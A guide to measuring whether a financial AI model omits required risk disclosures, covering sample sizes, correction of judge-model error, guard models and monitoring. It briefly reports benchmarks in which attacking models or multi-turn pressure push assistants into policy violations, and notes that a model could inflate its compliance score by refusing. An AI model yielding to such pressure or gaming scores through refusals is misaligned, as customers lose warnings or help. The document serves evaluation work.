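Two people should grade a sample independently before anyone grades the rest. If they often disagree, the pass criterion is probably too vague, and a judge model will have trouble applying it too.

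### Compare the same question

Graders who see one answer at a time can miss what a short answer leaves out, so they need to compare answers to the same question. The invented results below show why a firm should also count the answers that didn't require a disclosure.

| Result for 300 questions | No limit | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered a disclosure | 280 | 240 |
| Disclosure missing or inadequate | 14 | 36 |
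| Answered without triggering one | 12 | 45 |
| Refused to answer | 8 | 15 |
| Omission rate | 5% | 15% |

The one-sentence answers triggered fewer disclosures, partly because more of them were vague. If the vague answers were mostly to easy questions, comparing the two omission rates would be misleading because they cover different sets of questions. The firm can avoid this by comparing the rates only on questions that triggered a disclosure both times.

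Suppose a test has 230 pairs of answers, each with a one-sentence answer and an answer with no length limit. In 29 pairs, only the one-sentence answer lacked an adequate disclosure, and in four pairs, only the unlimited answer did. The difference is 25 out of 230, or about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16 points. This is strong evidence that asking for one sentence made the assistant omit disclosures.

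It also helps to run the condition with no length limit twice, because some disclosures will appear in one run but not the other by chance. Any effect of brevity should be clearly larger than that variation.

### What 300 clean answers prove

If an assistant includes the required disclosure in its answers to all 300 independent test questions, its true omission rate may still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no omissions is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out rates of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. In a service that gives 100,000 such answers a month, a 1% rate would leave about 1,000 of them without the disclosure.

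As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible omission rate is 3 divided by the number of clean answers, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. The rule applies to each duty separately. If the 300 questions cover ten duties equally, each duty has only 30 clean answers, and its omission rate could still be nearly 10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the same problem for safety tests. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with a 5% chance of error takes 299 prompts with no failures. Showing that a system has improved takes more, since 458 prompts with no failures are needed to favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by ten to one. A bank therefore needs a larger test to claim that a new system prompt halved the rate of omitted disclosures than to rule out a high rate.

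These figures hold only if the test questions resemble what customers ask. If they don't, the app could have a serious problem even after 3,000 clean test answers.

### Why repeats count for less

Asking 15 questions 20 times each gives much less information than asking 300 different questions, because the answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. If the assistant recognises "What has the fund returned?" as a trigger once, it will probably recognise it the next 19 times.

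Repeated answers to the same question reduce the effective sample size by an amount that depends on how similar they are. This similarity is measured by a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions and 1 when they always agree. With *m* answers per question, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

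*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a divisor of 5.9, so the sample was equivalent to only about 407 independent answers. If answers to the bank's 15 questions were as strongly correlated, its 300 answers would be equivalent to about 51. Finding no failures in the 300 answers would exclude only failure rates above about 6%.

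Repeats still help find questions that the assistant gets right only some of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. For groups of related questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error more when results within a group agree more closely. Paraphrases of one question form such a group, as do answers from one conversation. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the method tends to understate the uncertainty.

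Asking a judge model to grade the same answer repeatedly adds little information, because a judge that misreads an answer will usually misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were worth between one and two independent ratings on the main benchmark, so a majority vote of ten gives false reassurance.

### Correct for the judge's mistakes

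A judge model makes grading 1,500 answers affordable, but it makes errors, so the share of answers it flags can differ from the true omission rate. To measure those errors, the firm has people grade a sample of the answers and compares their grades with the judge's. The comparison gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real omissions it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of adequate answers it passes.

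Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first published for medical screening in 1978:

> True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected omission rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 60. About 31 are real omissions and 29 are false alarms, and the judge misses three or four more omissions. Nearly half the flags are wrong, even though the judge classifies most answers correctly, because adequate answers far outnumber omissions.

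The corrected figure is still uncertain. Suppose people graded 100 answers with omissions and 100 adequate ones to estimate the judge's errors. With 1,000 judged answers, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from 0% to about 7%. Judging a million answers would lower the top of that range only to about 6.5%, which fits the point in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that more automatic grading can't remove uncertainty about the judge itself. Having people grade more adequate answers helps, since the false alarms come from those. If people grade 1,000 of them, the interval narrows to between 1.5% and 5.7%.

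High overall accuracy is a poor reason to trust an automated judge. If 3% of answers have an omission, a judge that passes every answer is 97% accurate but finds none of the omissions.

The judge's error rates may also differ between long and short answers. Lee and colleagues show that their correction can remain valid when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. On biology questions, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when grading one model than when grading another. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to the wrong model being favoured with high confidence.

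Fiedler compared models, but comparing answer lengths carries a similar risk. Suppose 5% of full answers and 5% of one-sentence answers have an omission, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.97 for full answers and 0.92 for one-sentence answers, it will flag about 7% of full answers and 12% of one-sentence answers. The firm would wrongly conclude that brevity had caused omissions. People should therefore grade a sample from every length condition, and do so again whenever the firm changes the assistant's model.

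An assistant's compliance score also depends on the judge. Rhodes and Singer had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade the same stored answers. The judges ranked the tested models almost identically, but one model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by as much as 0.216 between judges. A bank that required a score of 0.90 could therefore pass its assistant with one judge and fail it with another. The judges also agreed less on weaker models, whose answers were more often borderline.

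A firm should therefore use the same judge throughout a comparison and treat its absolute scores with caution. The differences between scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the sample that all the judges graded was too small to show that they agreed on how much a model's score fell under pressure.

### Whether guard models notice what is missing

The FinGuard model from Dou and colleagues seems, on paper, to solve the judging problem. They measured it with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

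| Model | Customers' questions | Assistants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard (8 billion parameters) | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.26 | 64.09 |

FinGuard outperformed much larger models, which suggests that training on a specific rulebook matters more than size. But the test doesn't show that FinGuard can detect omitted risk disclosures. The instructions for the human experts defined an unsafe answer as one that gives actionable guidance, methods or encouragement for financial violations. "The fund has returned 8% a year" gives none of these, so an expert following the instructions would probably have labelled it safe.

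Of the 35 violation types, the closest to a missing risk warning is misleading marketing, which includes "hidden risks". Many of the others concern bribery, money laundering, forged documents and similar wrongdoing. Most of the test questions came from users with improper aims. Only 2.9% of the 1,020 examples paired an acceptable question with an unacceptable answer, which is the usual combination when a bank's assistant leaves out a warning.

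The answers averaged 1,723 tokens, or about 1,300 words, so the scores may not hold for two-sentence answers. The rules came from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and all the examples were in Chinese. Dou and colleagues adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources, which raised its F1 score on questions about consumer rights from 68.42 to 93.62. But all 100 test questions were violations, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and it didn't cover answers.

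A firm could use the same training method with examples of missing disclosures. Until someone does that and tests the result, a guard like FinGuard is better suited to catching harmful advice than missing disclosures.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether judge models detect what an assistant fails to do. They generated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance, and altered some of the assistant's instructions so that it broke known rules at known points. Judge models had to identify the rule that applied to each message and decide whether the assistant had followed it.

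In the insurance conversations, GPT-5 caught 84% of the violations and Gemini 3 Pro caught 95%. But GPT-5 judged every message correctly in only 30% of those conversations, and the best result in any field was 57%. The test included only violations that another judge had missed, so these were harder than typical cases.

GPT-5 judged some compliant messages too strictly, for example by demanding exact wording where the rule allowed a paraphrase. It was also too lenient with violations, and in the healthcare conversations it overlooked clearly missing steps, such as a request to upload a document. Its most common error was applying the wrong rule. This suggests giving the judge one duty at a time, with its trigger and pass criterion, instead of a whole rulebook, although Yang and colleagues didn't test that approach.

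### Check conversations of several turns

In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 company policies for assistants in 30 industries and tested six models on 1,100 things the policies prohibited. A judge model looked for clear violations.

| Test | Range of violation rates |
|---|---|
| One direct request | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Ordinary conversation, then the request | 0.1% to 7.9% |
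| Another model trying to cause a violation | 25.1% to 84.4% |

An ordinary conversation made little difference for five of the six models. The figures in the last row are high partly because the attacking model had up to five strategies and seven turns for each rule and needed only one success, so they describe a determined attacker better than a typical customer. The judge's agreement with people was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 between the two human graders.

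The study covered only what an assistant must not do. Including a required disclosure is a different task from avoiding a prohibited statement, and an assistant could omit the disclosure even when nobody is attacking it. A bank still needs to run its own test conversations in which the customer is merely impatient.

Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, found a similar weakness in finance. Their benchmark, CNFinBench, includes 321 four-turn conversations in which an attacker tries to wear down a model's compliance. Across the tested models, the average number of violations rose by 159% from the first turn to the second, so a one-turn test would have missed most of the violations.

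CNFinBench also contains standalone questions about risk control, and their results bear more directly on the problem of missing caveats. Models scored higher for sounding professional than for covering the relevant risks, so a grader who judges answers by tone could easily overlook what they leave out.

In a process such as a loan application, the order of events matters as much as the wording. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, which has 703 simulated support conversations, 230 of them about loan applications. An assistant scores zero for a conversation if it skips a required software action, takes an extra one or takes them in the wrong order. On the loan conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.651 when a single long prompt contained the whole procedure and 0.776 when software gave it one step at a time.

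JourneyBench doesn't check what the customer reads. A lender could adapt it by making "display the loan terms" a required action before "accept the application". This would test when the written disclosures appear, but a separate check would have to cover their content.

### Test whether the caveat is recoverable

A short answer may leave out a caveat and still convey its meaning. For example, an answer that says "You could lose some of your £5,000" doesn't also need "This fund can fall in value", but a search for the second sentence would wrongly flag the caveat as missing. Testers could reduce such false alarms by using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to check whether the short answer implies the caveat.

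*Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that automatic measures can miss the harm done by shortening an answer. The team, which also created MinimalLM, built a program that hides a sentence if an entailment model classifies it as already implied by the visible text. The results scored well on automatic measures, but when the researchers read 936 of the deletions, they judged that 59% had harmed the answer.

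One type of failure occurred in a list of names that repeated "It is a unisex name" after several entries. The program deleted the later copies because the same sentence was already visible, even though it was about a different name. An answer comparing two funds could fail the same way. If "This fund can fall in value" appears under both, deleting the second copy makes the second fund look safe.

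Raising the entailment model's confidence threshold didn't help, because identical sentences do imply each other. The researchers got better results when they let only text from the same list item justify a deletion and added several other restrictions. On new prompts, about 10% of the revised program's deletions were still harmful. Using a separate language model couldn't replace reading the deletions, because it rated about nine in ten of the original program's harmful deletions as recoverable.

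The method is also weak on words such as "may" and "must", which many financial caveats depend on. When the researchers changed such a word so that a sentence no longer matched the meaning of the visible text, the program would still have deleted the sentence in 49% of cases. A firm could use an entailment model to decide which short answers people should review first, comparing each product's text only with its own warning. It shouldn't use one to excuse a missing disclosure, because a rule may require the statement even if a careful reader could infer it.

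### Monitor the assistant after launch

Tests before launch cover only the questions that the firm thought of. Customers will ask others, so the firm needs to regularly grade a random sample of live chats.

Suppose a platform grades 60 answers a day that require a risk disclosure, and 1% of such answers normally omit it. An alarm that sounded at a single omission would go off on about 45% of days, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm that sounded only at three or more omissions would go off by chance on about one day in 45. If an update raised the omission rate to 5%, the second alarm would have a 58% chance of sounding on the first day and about an 83% chance of sounding within two days. Grading more answers each day would make it possible to detect smaller changes.

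The sample must also include answers that the software classed as having no trigger, or reviewers will never see the triggers it missed. Complaints and chats that staff flag are worth reading too, but including them in the random sample would distort the rate.

A bank should count refusals separately from compliance. Rhodes and Singer left them out of their compliance score and reported them alongside it, since a model could otherwise improve its score by declining to answer. Their test suite also defines a measure of how often a model selectively omits a required disclosure under pressure, but they haven't yet tested any model with it. A bank should track vague answers in the same way as refusals. If the omission rate falls from 5% to 2% while the share of questions that get a useful answer falls from 90% to 60%, the assistant has mostly become less helpful.

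The firm should repeat the full test whenever it changes something that could affect the answers or their appearance:

- the model, including an update by the supplier
- the system prompt, a length limit or an inserted warning
- the documents that the assistant searches
- the guard model
- the layout of the chat window or the synthetic voice

The old and new versions should answer the same fixed set of questions so that the firm can compare their answers pair by pair. Rhodes and Singer freeze their questions for this reason. A fixed set gradually becomes less useful if staff adjust the prompt until the answers to those questions pass, so each run should also include some new questions that the people who write the prompt haven't seen.

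The text the model produced may differ from what the customer saw. The app might cut off the last line on a small phone, hide it behind a "more" button or fail to load the panel that holds the warning. Testers should run a sample of questions on real devices, including one set to large type, and save screenshots. For voice, they need a recording, because a log can contain a full disclosure even if the customer interrupted before hearing it. The app can also record when each message or panel appeared, so testers can check the timing in live chats.

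For every graded answer, the firm should keep the conversation, the versions of the model and system prompt, the documents the assistant used, the text as displayed, the grades and the version of the judge. Rhodes and Singer's records let them regrade old answers with a new judge without rerunning the tested models. A bank that discovers a flaw in its judge could do the same to count how many past customers missed a disclosure. These records contain people's financial details, so the firm should limit who can read them and delete them once it no longer needs them for legal or testing purposes.
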